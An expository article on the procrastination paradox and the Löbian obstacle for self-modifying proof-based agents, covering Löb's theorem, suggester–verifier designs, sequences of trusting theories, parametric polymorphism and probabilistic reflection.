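The post concedes that a realistic AI would work very differently and that formal logic describes most of the world poorly. It defends the simplification by arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to program a player with limited power. One commenter replied that a self-improving AI could just as well be modelled on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own scoring, and that with so many candidates, work on any one model would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Fallenstein and Soares partly answer this objection with a narrower claim. They expect a machine to use some kind of formal logic when it needs very high confidence about a successor's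 source code, even if it reasons about the physical world in other ways.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only if it has a proof, in a formal theory T, that its action is safe. It wants to leave the next decision to a copy of itself. It reasons that the copy will act only if it has a proof in T that its action is safe, and that whatever T proves is true, so the copy's action will be safe.

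For the agent to use this argument, T itself must prove the second premise. For every statement S that the copy might rely on, T must prove

if S is provable in T, then S.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic can prove the sentence "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove. The theorem applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, including ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

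If S is the statement "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves S, then S" amounts to "T is consistent", and Löb's theorem reduces to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. The general case follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Then the larger theory formed by adding "not S" to T as an axiom proves that T does not prove S. The larger theory thereby proves its own consistency, because adding "not S" to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves S. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S.

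The agent needs the second premise for every claim of safety that its copy might prove, whether or not the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved the premise for every such claim would also prove the claims themselves, and so would prove every action safe. A theory that doesn't prove every action safe therefore can't prove the premise for every claim, and the agent's argument for trusting its own copy fails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

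The obstacle also arises when an agent does not change its code. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, addresses agents that cannot affirm the soundness of their own reasoning, and proposes giving them a separate notion of what they may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The usual assumptions of such a logic make it inconsistent once it can express sentences that refer to themselves.

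### The paradox in words

An agent cannot safely assume that its successor reasons correctly. The constant button, which is worth the same whenever someone presses it, shows why. If the agent waits, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same situation in the next cycle. It presses the button unless it has an argument that someone will press it anyway.

Fallenstein and Soares have the agent consider waiting and reason in the following steps:

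1. In the next cycle, the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses then, it achieves the goal.
3. If it waits then, it will have found an argument that a press will come later still.
4. The agent's arguments are correct, so in that case a press will come later still.
5. Either way a press will come, so the agent may wait now.

The agent waits. The next cycle is no different, so it reasons in the same way and waits again, and it never presses.

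Step 3 is true, since the agent waits only when it has such an argument. The mistake is in step 4. The argument the agent will find in the next cycle is this same argument, which depends on the one it will find in the cycle after that, and so on without end.

If there were a last cycle, m, the reasoning would be sound. The agent would press in cycle m because no later press would be possible, leaving it no argument for waiting. In every earlier cycle, it could therefore correctly trust its successors to press. It would press at the last moment and achieve its goal, like the finite-lifetime agents that break ties in favour of waiting. Without a last cycle, the agent can still argue in each cycle for leaving the press to its successor, but it never reaches a cycle in which it has to press.

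*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes a similar puzzle, the "procrastinator paradox". A sender wants a receiver to learn the value of a bit, but messages may get lost. The sender transmits in each round unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn the bit even without a message in that round. One solution is for the sender to assume that if it does not transmit now, it never will. It then treats every transmission as critical and transmits in every round. An agent that made the same assumption about the constant button would press it at once. But the assumption can be false, and it would stop the agent from leaving anything to a later version of itself, even when waiting was plainly better.

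### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares built the reasoning into a formal agent design to find which assumption causes the trouble. The agent has a default action for each observation it might make. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action, but it must supply a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a second component, the verifier, finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

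The suggester can be highly intelligent and unreliable, since the agent's safety does not depend on it. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default, whatever the suggester proposes. A cautious designer might choose "do nothing" as the default and hope that the suggester finds something better. The agent only needs a definition of expected utility that proofs can refer to, and does not have to calculate any expected utility itself.

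For the constant button, let the default be to press. Write U(press) and U(wait) for the expected utilities of the two actions, with U(press) = 1. If the agent waits, the same program faces the same situation in the next cycle. Call the action that the program will then take a′. Waiting is worth whatever that action is worth:

U(wait) = U(a′).

Now assume that T trusts itself, meaning that T proves "if S is provable in T, then S" for all the statements S in question. T can then prove the following:

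1. By the program's code, either a′ is the default, pressing, or T proves that U(a′) ≥ U(press).
2. If a′ is pressing, then U(a′) = U(press).
3. If T proves that U(a′) ≥ U(press), then U(a′) ≥ U(press), because T trusts itself.
4. In both cases, U(a′) ≥ U(press).
5. Since U(wait) = U(a′), it follows that U(wait) ≥ U(press).

The last line is what the verifier requires. If a suggester proposes waiting and attaches this proof, the verifier accepts the proposal and the agent waits in the first cycle. The program and the situation never change, so the same proof passes in every later cycle and the agent never presses the button.

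Once a′ is known to be waiting, the equation U(wait) = U(a′) becomes U(wait) = U(wait), which any number satisfies. The optimality equation for the same button also fails to determine a unique value. The true value of always waiting, 0, follows only from the whole infinite history.

### The assumption at fault

The derivation correctly assumes that waiting passes the decision to an identical program and that this program's default is as good as pressing now. The first two lines are also correct, since they only describe the code and compare pressing with pressing. Only the third line relies on T proving that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can prove this for a conclusion it does not already prove.

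The button example shows the inconsistency. The program is deterministic, so T can prove each step of its calculation, and therefore that it waits. Every later cycle is identical, so T can also prove that nobody ever presses the button. If T's description of the button includes that a never-pressed button is worth 0, T proves both that U(wait) = 0 and that U(wait) is at least 1.

An inconsistent theory can prove anything, so a suggester could get the verifier to approve any action, including a disastrous one. Endless waiting is a milder result, and a suggester can cause it without malice, just by finding a natural-looking argument.

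If the suggester must prove that its action is strictly better than the default, the derivation of delay fails for the constant button, where no action is worth more than 1, but still works for the improving button. In cycle k the default is worth 1 − 1/k, while a trusted successor will do at least as well as its own default, which is worth 1 − 1/(k + 1), so waiting appears strictly better in every cycle. The stricter rule also cannot repair T, which can still prove anything if it trusts itself.

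Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to extend beyond formal proof, because the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. They cite a system that replaces proofs with probabilities and has nearly the same problem. Work on tiling has also moved away from proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

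### The same button with standard set theory

If T is ZFC, the third line of the derivation is unavailable. The suggester then has no acceptable proof in favour of waiting, so the agent takes its default action and presses the button in the first cycle. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

If ZFC is consistent, a cleverer suggester cannot change this, because it could not find a valid ZFC proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If it did, the agent would wait in every cycle, and one could prove this in ZFC by following the program's calculation. ZFC would then prove both that waiting is worth 0 and that it is worth at least 1, a contradiction.

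If the default were to wait, the design would guarantee only that the agent did no worse than never pressing. A suggester could easily get pressing approved, since no action is worth more than 1. But if it proposed nothing, the agent would wait forever, even if all its beliefs were correct.

The failure that protects the agent on the constant button also prevents it from making obviously good decisions. Suppose a button pays 1/2 in cycle 1 and 1 in cycle 2 and then stops working. The default is again to press. Waiting once is better, because the successor will press by default and collect 1. But the successor will depart from that default if its suggester offers a proof in ZFC that 0 is at least 1. To rule this out in general, the agent would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot do within ZFC, by Gödel's theorem. Unless the agent can calculate exactly what the successor's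 suggester will propose, it must press immediately and accept 1/2.

Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for self-improving programs, have a further problem. Such a machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that carrying on, the default, means continuing to act on proofs. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that carrying on means acting on an inconsistent theory. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier would accept any policy the suggester offered, possibly even the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. A default that is a simple action, such as pressing a button, avoids this problem.

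*Vingean Reflection* compares the two dangers to Scylla and Charybdis. An agent that trusts its successors too little rejects safe ones, and an agent that trusts them too much may leave its task to them forever.

### An infinite sequence of theories

Löb's theorem limits a theory's ability to prove its own soundness, but a theory can safely prove the soundness of a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore considered an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on. This way, no agent has to trust its own theory.

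The simplest version fails because all of its theories are inconsistent. In this version, each Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, together with the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves S, then S" for every statement S. Stiennon writes up a proof of the inconsistency in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. The definition is circular, because it defines each theory in terms of the next, but Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein showed that such a definition has only one solution. The definition is satisfied if every theory proves everything, because when Tₙ₊₁ proves everything, the axioms of Tₙ let Tₙ prove everything too. Since there is no other solution, the theories must all prove everything, which makes them useless.

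Herreshoff kept the theories consistent by adding a condition to the axioms. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as ZFC. Checking this for any particular n is a routine calculation, so each theory can confirm that its own condition holds. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. This blocks an argument that works in the simple version, where raising every index in a theory's proofs by one turns them into proofs in the next theory, and the theory therefore comes to trust itself.

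Yudkowsky used the button to show a remaining flaw in such a sequence. His note *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of seven brief reports that MIRI released from a workshop in December 2013, gives each theory Tₙ to an agent Aₙ. The agent looks for a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will press the button, and presses the button itself only if it finds none.

Aₙ's successor, Aₙ₊₁, will either press or wait. If Aₙ₊₁ waits, it must have found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some later agent presses, and Tₙ treats as true whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves. Aₙ can therefore prove that a later agent presses in either case, so it waits. The same holds for every n, so no agent presses, and every theory in the sequence proves the false statement that a later agent will.

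The paradox has become a proof that if a program can list the theories in an endless sequence and each theory trusts the next completely, none of them is sound. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein confirms that Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound, and gives a weaker kind of sequence whose theories are sound.

Tₙ is consistent even though it proves that someone will press and nobody does. It can prove that any particular later agent waits, using a separate calculation for each, but it cannot prove the single statement that all of them wait. Its false prediction therefore never contradicts any finite set of these results. The single self-trusting theory could not stay consistent in this way, because every cycle ran the same program and one calculation settled what the program would do in all of them.

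Fallenstein also observed that the first theory in such a sequence, T₀, proves everything that the later theories prove. If Tₙ₊₁ proves a statement, Tₙ can prove that it does. Because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it then proves the statement itself. Tₙ therefore proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and the result for T₀ follows by induction. Each theory in the sequence trusts a weaker one, even though the sequence is infinite.

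One reader concluded that such sequences could never have been useful, because one could always use T₀ alone. Fallenstein replied that the later theories have a purpose, because an agent that uses T₀ can justify building one that uses T₁ but not another that uses T₀. Rejecting a theory because a stronger one exists would also rule out every sound theory, since adding a statement of its consistency always produces a stronger one. The collapse is no reason to give up on endless sequences, although the unsoundness of these particular theories is a good reason not to use them.

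### What the agent could do and what it will do

The trusting agent and the undiscounted maximizer both wait because each cycle appears to preserve the value on offer, though their underlying reasons differ. In the terms of the 1960s theory, waiting is conserving for either button, but always waiting is not equalizing, so neither agent ever collects anything.

| Agent and button | Reason for waiting | Is the reason true? | Best policy |
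|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted maximizer, improving button | A later press could pay more | Yes | None |
| Undiscounted maximizer, constant button | A later press could pay as much | Yes | Press in any cycle |
| Trusting agent, constant button | A later press will come | No | Press in any cycle |

On the constant button, the maximizer's only mistake is how it breaks ties, because it could in fact press later. The trusting agent wrongly predicts what it will do, and waiting is reasonable given that prediction. Changing how the trusting agent breaks ties would stop the delay on this button but leave its false belief in place.

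This difference is easy to miss because Casper also uses the usual name, "procrastination paradoxes", for cases such as the growing reservoir of utility, which involve neither a successor's proofs nor a theory that trusts itself. There is no best time to tap the reservoir because the reward grows without limit, and a sounder theory would not change that.

If its theory is sound, an agent that uses the suggester and verifier won't put off pressing the improving button forever, even though no pressing time is best. Suppose the agent is in cycle 2, where its default is to press for 1/2. It will wait only if it has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1/2. Since the theory is sound, what it proves is true, so the button will eventually be pressed and the expected payment will be at least 1/2. If the agent waited forever, the theorem would be false. The design rules out endless delay by comparing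 each action with a definite default and counting only what the successor will actually do, while the maximizer counts everything the successor could do. The drawback is that the agent may settle for 1/2 if the suggester finds nothing better.

Discounting, by contrast, removes the natural argument for waiting at the constant button, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a press in the next cycle is worth only 0.9 of a press now. But discounting changes only the agent's preferences, and the fault is in the theory. A theory that trusts itself is still inconsistent, and a suggester can still use Löb's theorem to construct a proof that waiting is at least as good.

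A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox deserved much attention, since infinite situations seem unlikely and many ways of reasoning give wrong answers about them. This is a fair objection to using the button to predict what real machines will do. It is a weaker objection to the Löbian obstacle, which doesn't require an infinite future. Even with the button that stops working after two cycles, an agent using ZFC gets only half of what it could have had.

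## Theories that allow trust without endless delay, 2013–2024

Since 2013, logicians and AI researchers have looked for theories that let a proof-based agent trust its successors without putting a task off forever. The constant button is a convenient test because an agent passes if it presses the button in any cycle.

### Seven rewrites

The simplest repair, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, gives each successor a weaker theory. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares describe, T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axiom "if Tₙ proves S, then S" for every statement S. No theory has such axioms about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not rule out the construction. The theories are all consistent under an assumption that set theorists usually make to show that ZFC is consistent.

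An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that a successor reasoning in T₆ will do at least as well as the successor's default. That successor can trust one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in ZFC, and the same argument cannot justify an eighth rewrite.

Suppose the default is to press the constant button, and waiting moves the agent one theory down. A suggester that favours delay can get waiting approved in cycles 1 to 7. In cycle 8 the agent reasons in ZFC, where the proof needed to approve waiting is not available, so it presses and gets 1. The starting level works like a finite lifetime because it creates a last cycle, which an infinite horizon lacks. With the improving button, the same agent gets 7/8, and an agent that starts from T₉₉ gets 0.99.

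Each theory completely trusts the one below it, so the agent can have any goal it can state, including that someone eventually presses the button. But the designer must fix the number of rewrites in advance, which is a drawback for a machine meant to keep improving itself.

Arranging the theories in a circle does not help. Suppose T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent, and so on until the last theory proved T₀ consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that T₀ could then combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

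### An endless sequence of sound theories

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano obtained an endless sequence by having each theory trust the next one less. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with one more axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Each theory can check Herreshoff's condition for its own n. If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ can therefore prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It cannot prove that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

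The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The condition in Tₙ fails, so its extra axiom adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds that this slightly stronger theory is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

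If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would go on to prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. T₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. The one axiom that each theory adds to Peano arithmetic is thus true, so every theory in the sequence is sound.

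An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of statements of the form "every n has property P", provided that a calculation can settle whether any particular n has P. If the successor's theory, Tₙ₊₁, proved a false statement of this form, some number would be a counterexample. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that this number lacks P, so it would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in the agent's own theory, Tₙ, so the agent can accept any such statement that Tₙ₊₁ proves. Fallenstein's example of a goal with this form is "do not destroy the world", provided that a calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

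This is already enough to handle the button that stops working after two cycles, where an agent using ZFC could get only 1/2. If the agent uses Tₙ and its successor uses Tₙ₊₁, the agent can trust the successor's theory to compare two known payments correctly, because such a comparison can be checked. The agent can therefore prove that the successor will press the button, so it waits and receives 1.

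Logicians already had sequences of this kind. Łełyk and Walsh credit the first to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, who were answering a question of Gaifman's. The same result also shows that if a program can list the theories and they are consistent, Peano arithmetic cannot prove in a single statement that every one of them proves the next consistent. Each agent in such a sequence can therefore justify its own successor, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove in a single statement that all of them can.

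Later theories in Fallenstein's sequence prove less than earlier ones, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, while Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. A common measure of mathematical strength assigns each theory an ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting numbers into the infinite. But ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of Peano arithmetic.

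### Why "eventually" has the wrong form

"Someone eventually presses the button" means that there is a cycle in which someone presses it. A record of finitely many cycles can confirm this statement if it is true, but no such record can refute it if it is false, because after a million cycles of waiting someone might still press in the next. A consistent theory can therefore prove the statement even when it is false, as Herreshoff's theories do.

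For this reason, Tₙ cannot derive that someone will press from the fact that its successor has a proof that someone will. The argument for waiting at the constant button relies on this step. Without it, an agent that presses by default has no reason to wait, so it presses in cycle 1. A clever suggester might find another proof in favour of waiting, but because the theory is sound, someone would then press later.

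Fallenstein's theories therefore avoid endless delay, but an agent that uses them cannot rely on a successor's proofs when it leaves that successor an "eventually" goal. It can rely on them when the goal has a deadline, such as "someone presses the button by cycle 100", because any claim about a fixed number of cycles can be checked.

### Discounted goals contain a deadline

A discount turns an open-ended comparison into one of the trusted form. Let aₜ be the expected reward t cycles from now if the agent takes the suggested action, and dₜ the expected reward if it takes the default. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ have a finite sum. The suggester must prove

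γ₀a₀ + γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + … ≥ γ₀d₀ + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Both sides are infinite sums, which no calculation can finish adding up. Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with an equivalent one. For all i and j,

(γ₀a₀ + … + γᵢaᵢ) + (γᵢ₊₁ + γᵢ₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀d₀ + … + γⱼdⱼ.

The left side is the suggested action's reward up to cycle i, plus the most it could earn afterwards. The right side is the default's reward up to cycle j. If the suggested action is at least as good overall, the left side is never smaller than the right, because the left is an upper bound on the suggested action's total reward and the right is a lower bound on the default's. Conversely, if the inequality holds for all i and j, letting both grow recovers the original comparison.

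The sum of the remaining weights equals the total weight minus the weights already used. If all the numbers are rational and a program can compute them, a calculation can check the inequality for any particular i and j. The claim therefore has the form "for all i and j, a checkable property holds", so Tₙ proves it whenever Tₙ₊₁ does.

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a bad suggestion is worth 0.4 when the default is worth 0.5. After five cycles the remaining weight is 1/32, or about 0.031. The suggested action can then reach at most 0.431, while the default has already collected at least 0.469, so five cycles are enough to disprove the false claim. Without a discount, the remaining weight is infinite, so the most the suggested action could reach always exceeds what the default has collected, and no finite record can disprove a false claim. The repair depends on late events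 making little difference, the same property that guarantees optimal policies.

The suggester must be required to prove that its action is at least as good as the default. A claim that the action is strictly better is existential, because it is true only if there are some i and j at which the action's lead exceeds all the reward the default could still yield. A designer who requires strict improvement, as Schmidhuber did with the Gödel machine, therefore loses the benefit of Fallenstein's theories.

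Another button is worth 2^(−t) if someone presses it at time t, counting from t = 0. Claiming that this button will yield at least 1/1,000 is equivalent to claiming that someone will press it by time 9, since a press is worth 1/512 at time 9 and only 1/1,024 at time 10. The corresponding claim about the constant button is that someone will press it at some time, however late.

An agent whose default is to press the halving button at time 0 does so, because waiting is worth at most 1/2 and no sound theory proves that this is as good as the reward of 1 for pressing now. With a worse default, the agent can use its trust in later versions and still not wait forever. If the default is to wait until time 3 and then press for a reward of 1/8, the agent can justify leaving the button to its successor at times 0, 1 and 2. At time 3, waiting is worth at most 1/16, so the agent presses. Discounting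 alone could not repair a theory that trusts itself, but combining it with a sound sequence of theories restores much of the trust the agent needs.

### How far trust can go in an endless sequence

Another approach is to keep the undiscounted goal and look for theories that trust each other about more kinds of statements. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), by Pakhomov and Walsh, shows where such trust must stop, although it does not discuss agents.

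| Form of statement | Example | Can an endless sequence support this trust? |
|---|---|---|
| For all n | The alarm never sounds | Yes |
| There is an n | Someone eventually presses the button | Yes |
| For every m there is an n | Every request eventually gets an answer | Yes |
| There is an m such that for all n | From some cycle on, the alarm stays silent | No |

The last column covers sequences of theories that a program can list. No theory in such a sequence proves a false statement of the given form, and each theory proves that the next one proves no false statement of that form.

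The sequence behind the second and third rows uses a countdown. Each theory includes the false axiom that some number p encodes a proof, in a stronger theory of arithmetic, of a false "there is" statement. The nth theory adds that p − n further steps of trust are available. No such p exists, but each theory can rule out small numbers one at a time and so prove that p is larger than any of them. However many steps the agents take, the next theory can still prove that the countdown has not reached zero. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the false axiom leads to no false theorem of the first three forms.

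These theories let an agent trust its successor about the constant button and still prevent endless delay. Suppose each agent in a line has a fixed time to search for a proof that a later agent will press, and presses if it finds none. A calculation can settle what any particular agent does, so "a later agent presses" is a "there is" statement. If every agent found a proof, all of them would wait, and the theories would have proved a false "there is" statement, which is impossible. Some agent must therefore run out of time and press.

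The time limit matters because an agent that can search forever presses only if no proof exists. "This agent presses" is then a claim about all possible proofs, so "some later agent presses" has the form in the last row of the table. Yudkowsky's line of agents searched without a limit, so his argument that their theories must be unsound is consistent with the table.

The "No" in the last row also follows from Gödel's theorem. Let D be the statement that a program can list a sequence with this much trust. Removing the first theory from such a sequence leaves another such sequence. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound for statements of this form. T₀ is also consistent with every true statement of the third form, including "for every later theory there is a proof that the next one is sound". So T₀ is consistent with the list that starts at T₁ being such a sequence, and therefore with D. Elementary arithmetic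 together with D can prove all of this, so it proves its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so D is false.

The answer can change if the theories need not be listable by a program. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences with stronger trust using definitions that no program can follow, and they find that the result also depends on how arithmetic describes the sequence. These constructions do not help agents that each build their successor by calculation, because a program can reproduce the resulting list. For a still stronger kind of soundness, which covers statements about all sets of whole numbers, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is no endless sequence at all, so every chain of such trust ends, like the one that began with T₇.

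Complete trust is possible if the theories only have to be consistent. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a sequence by Albert Visser in which each theory trusts the next about every arithmetical statement. Like Herreshoff's sequence, it relies on a condition about contradictions in set theory, and its theories prove some "there is" statements that are false, which is the worst kind of error for an agent at the constant button.

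### The same theory at different times

In all of these sequences, the successor uses a different theory from its parent's. Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's that appears in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, lets both use the same theory. It relies on the successor making its proofs one time step later.

The theory, P, is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ for a whole number whose value it leaves open. For every statement φ(κ), P has the axiom

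if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent using P can thus trust P's theorems, but only after lowering κ by one. If κ is 0, the axioms hold because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. If they hold when κ is n, then everything P proves is true for n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, P's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for, so P is consistent.

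Suppose an agent must keep a reactor cool, and it acts only if P proves that the reactor will stay cool for the next κ steps. It considers handing over to a successor with the same theory and rule. The successor will act only if P proves that the reactor will stay cool for κ steps from then on, and the parent can trust that proof for κ − 1 of those steps. If the parent can also show that the reactor stays cool during the one-step handover, it has the κ steps it needs and may build the successor. The successor can justify a successor of its own in the same way.

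A reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* suspected that the chain of agents was finite, because some agent would eventually discover that κ was too small to continue. Someone explained in reply that such an agent never learns anything about κ and can always build another like itself. Since P's theorems hold for every value of κ, the reactor stays cool for any number of steps.

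However, the goal must divide into conditions on separate time steps, and "someone eventually presses the button" does not divide this way. The nearest substitute is "someone presses within κ steps". To approve waiting, the agent would have to prove that this holds even if κ is 0, when no time is left. It cannot prove this, so if its default is to press, it presses at once. The design avoids endless delay on the constant button because the agent does not leave the press to a successor.

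*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes another step-by-step rule: agent X accepts Y as its successor if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X then accepts itself, modified versions of itself, and every program that Peano arithmetic proves will never lose. If X does not lose in one step, neither does Y. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and so on for any number of steps.

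This works for goals whose failure shows up at a definite time. An agent that waits at the constant button never fails at a definite time, because at every step someone could still press the button. If losing means that the button can no longer yield its reward, the rule approves waiting forever, even though everything the agent has proved is true. The rule omits the part of the goal that the agent fails to achieve. Any goal that consists only of avoiding a loss at each step has this weakness, so the other designs can have it too if a designer replaces "press the button" with "never lose the chance to press it".

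### Assertible, but not therefore true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a theory in which the theory's own theorems can be called "assertible", a weaker notion than "true". A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The theory allows the inference from A to "A is assertible", but has no general principle for the reverse inference. Weaver leaves that principle out because adopting it would mean accepting every proof as sound, including proofs that use the principle itself.

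This restriction lets the theory handle sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible by the first rule and not assertible by its own content, so the theory proves that L is false. Deriving a contradiction would then require inferring L from "L is assertible", which the theory cannot do. The theory also cannot make the usual assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

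Within these limits, Weaver's theory proves that each of its theorems is assertible and that its consistency is assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible.

Weaver then adds a rule for action, which he calls the box rule. If a statement permits an action, so does the statement that it is assertible. Suppose a machine may open a valve once it has proved A, and its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports a proof of A. An ordinary proof-based machine would have to fetch the proof and check every line, although the outcome is already known. Weaver's machine infers from the report that A is assertible and opens the valve. It can do the same if it shows that a proof exists but the proof is far too long to write out, or if it has established only that A is either true or provable.

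In these cases the second agent only thinks. Weaver thinks letting it act is much harder, because the first agent must then approve in advance every judgment the second might make. He suggests a restricted machine whose successor may prove theorems but not act, and a more speculative solution for successors that do act. In that solution, the first agent needs a proof that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second needs κ₂ repetitions, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, the third needs κ₃, and so on without end. Each agent can then justify activating the next. These numbers have no definite values, but Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as very large. He calls the approach nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

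Weaver does not discuss the button, but his solution for acting successors does not prevent endless delay. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the constant button, and each agent can either press it or activate the next agent. Pressing achieves the goal, so every agent has at least one permitted action. The first agent can therefore prove that the second will act in some way, which it must also do before it may activate the second. By the same reasoning, the second may activate the third. If every agent prefers to activate the next one, nobody presses and no agent breaks a rule. The agents have proved only that success is assertible many times over, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this leads to a press.

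The box rule is safer when the second agent only proves theorems, because ordinary soundness then protects the first agent. The first agent can have any goal that its theory can express and can act on proofs it has not read, but it must still take the actions itself.

### Dropping introspection

The two logics in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoid Löb's theorem by removing one of the assumptions behind it. Besides a self-referential sentence, the theorem needs three principles:

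- An agent that believes A, and believes that A implies B, also believes B.
- The agent believes everything that the logic proves.
- An agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

The new logics drop the third principle, positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief. They keep the assumptions that knowledge is true and that beliefs do not contradict each other. In place of introspection, one logic allows an agent to believe A only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows A. The other requires only that the agent's evidence leave it possible that the agent knows A.

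This is a coherent account of belief, but it gives an agent little reason to trust a successor. The agent can be sure that its successor does not believe contradictions. But even if the successor believes that someone will press the button, the agent cannot conclude that someone will. The argument for waiting depends on that step, so it fails.

Both logics include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which would give the agent the trust it wants. But with self-referential sentences, this axiom causes an inconsistency even without introspection. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, N would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know N, which is N itself. Since the agent knows everything the logic proves, it does know N, a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. The logics block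 the proof of Löb's theorem, but they cannot both include the self-referential sentences they were designed for and guarantee that knowledge is true.

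## The paradox with probabilities in place of proofs, 2013–2025

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. An agent that assigns probabilities does not have to prove that its successor is right, so researchers hoped it could trust the successor without contradiction. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a logic for such an agent.

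### A logic that knows its own probabilities

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. By that theorem, a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Christiano's logic replaces truth with probability. It gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), and it has a symbol for P, so it can also form sentences about these probabilities. The reflection principle connects the two levels. For all rational numbers a and b,

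if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The quotation marks show that the inner P is part of a sentence of the logic. The logic thus assigns probability 1 to statements that place each of its own probabilities within any margin, however small, but not necessarily to a statement of the exact value.

The condition has to use strict inequalities. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version that requires only a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were 1/2, setting both a and b to 1/2 would require the logic to be certain that a number lies strictly between 1/2 and 1/2.

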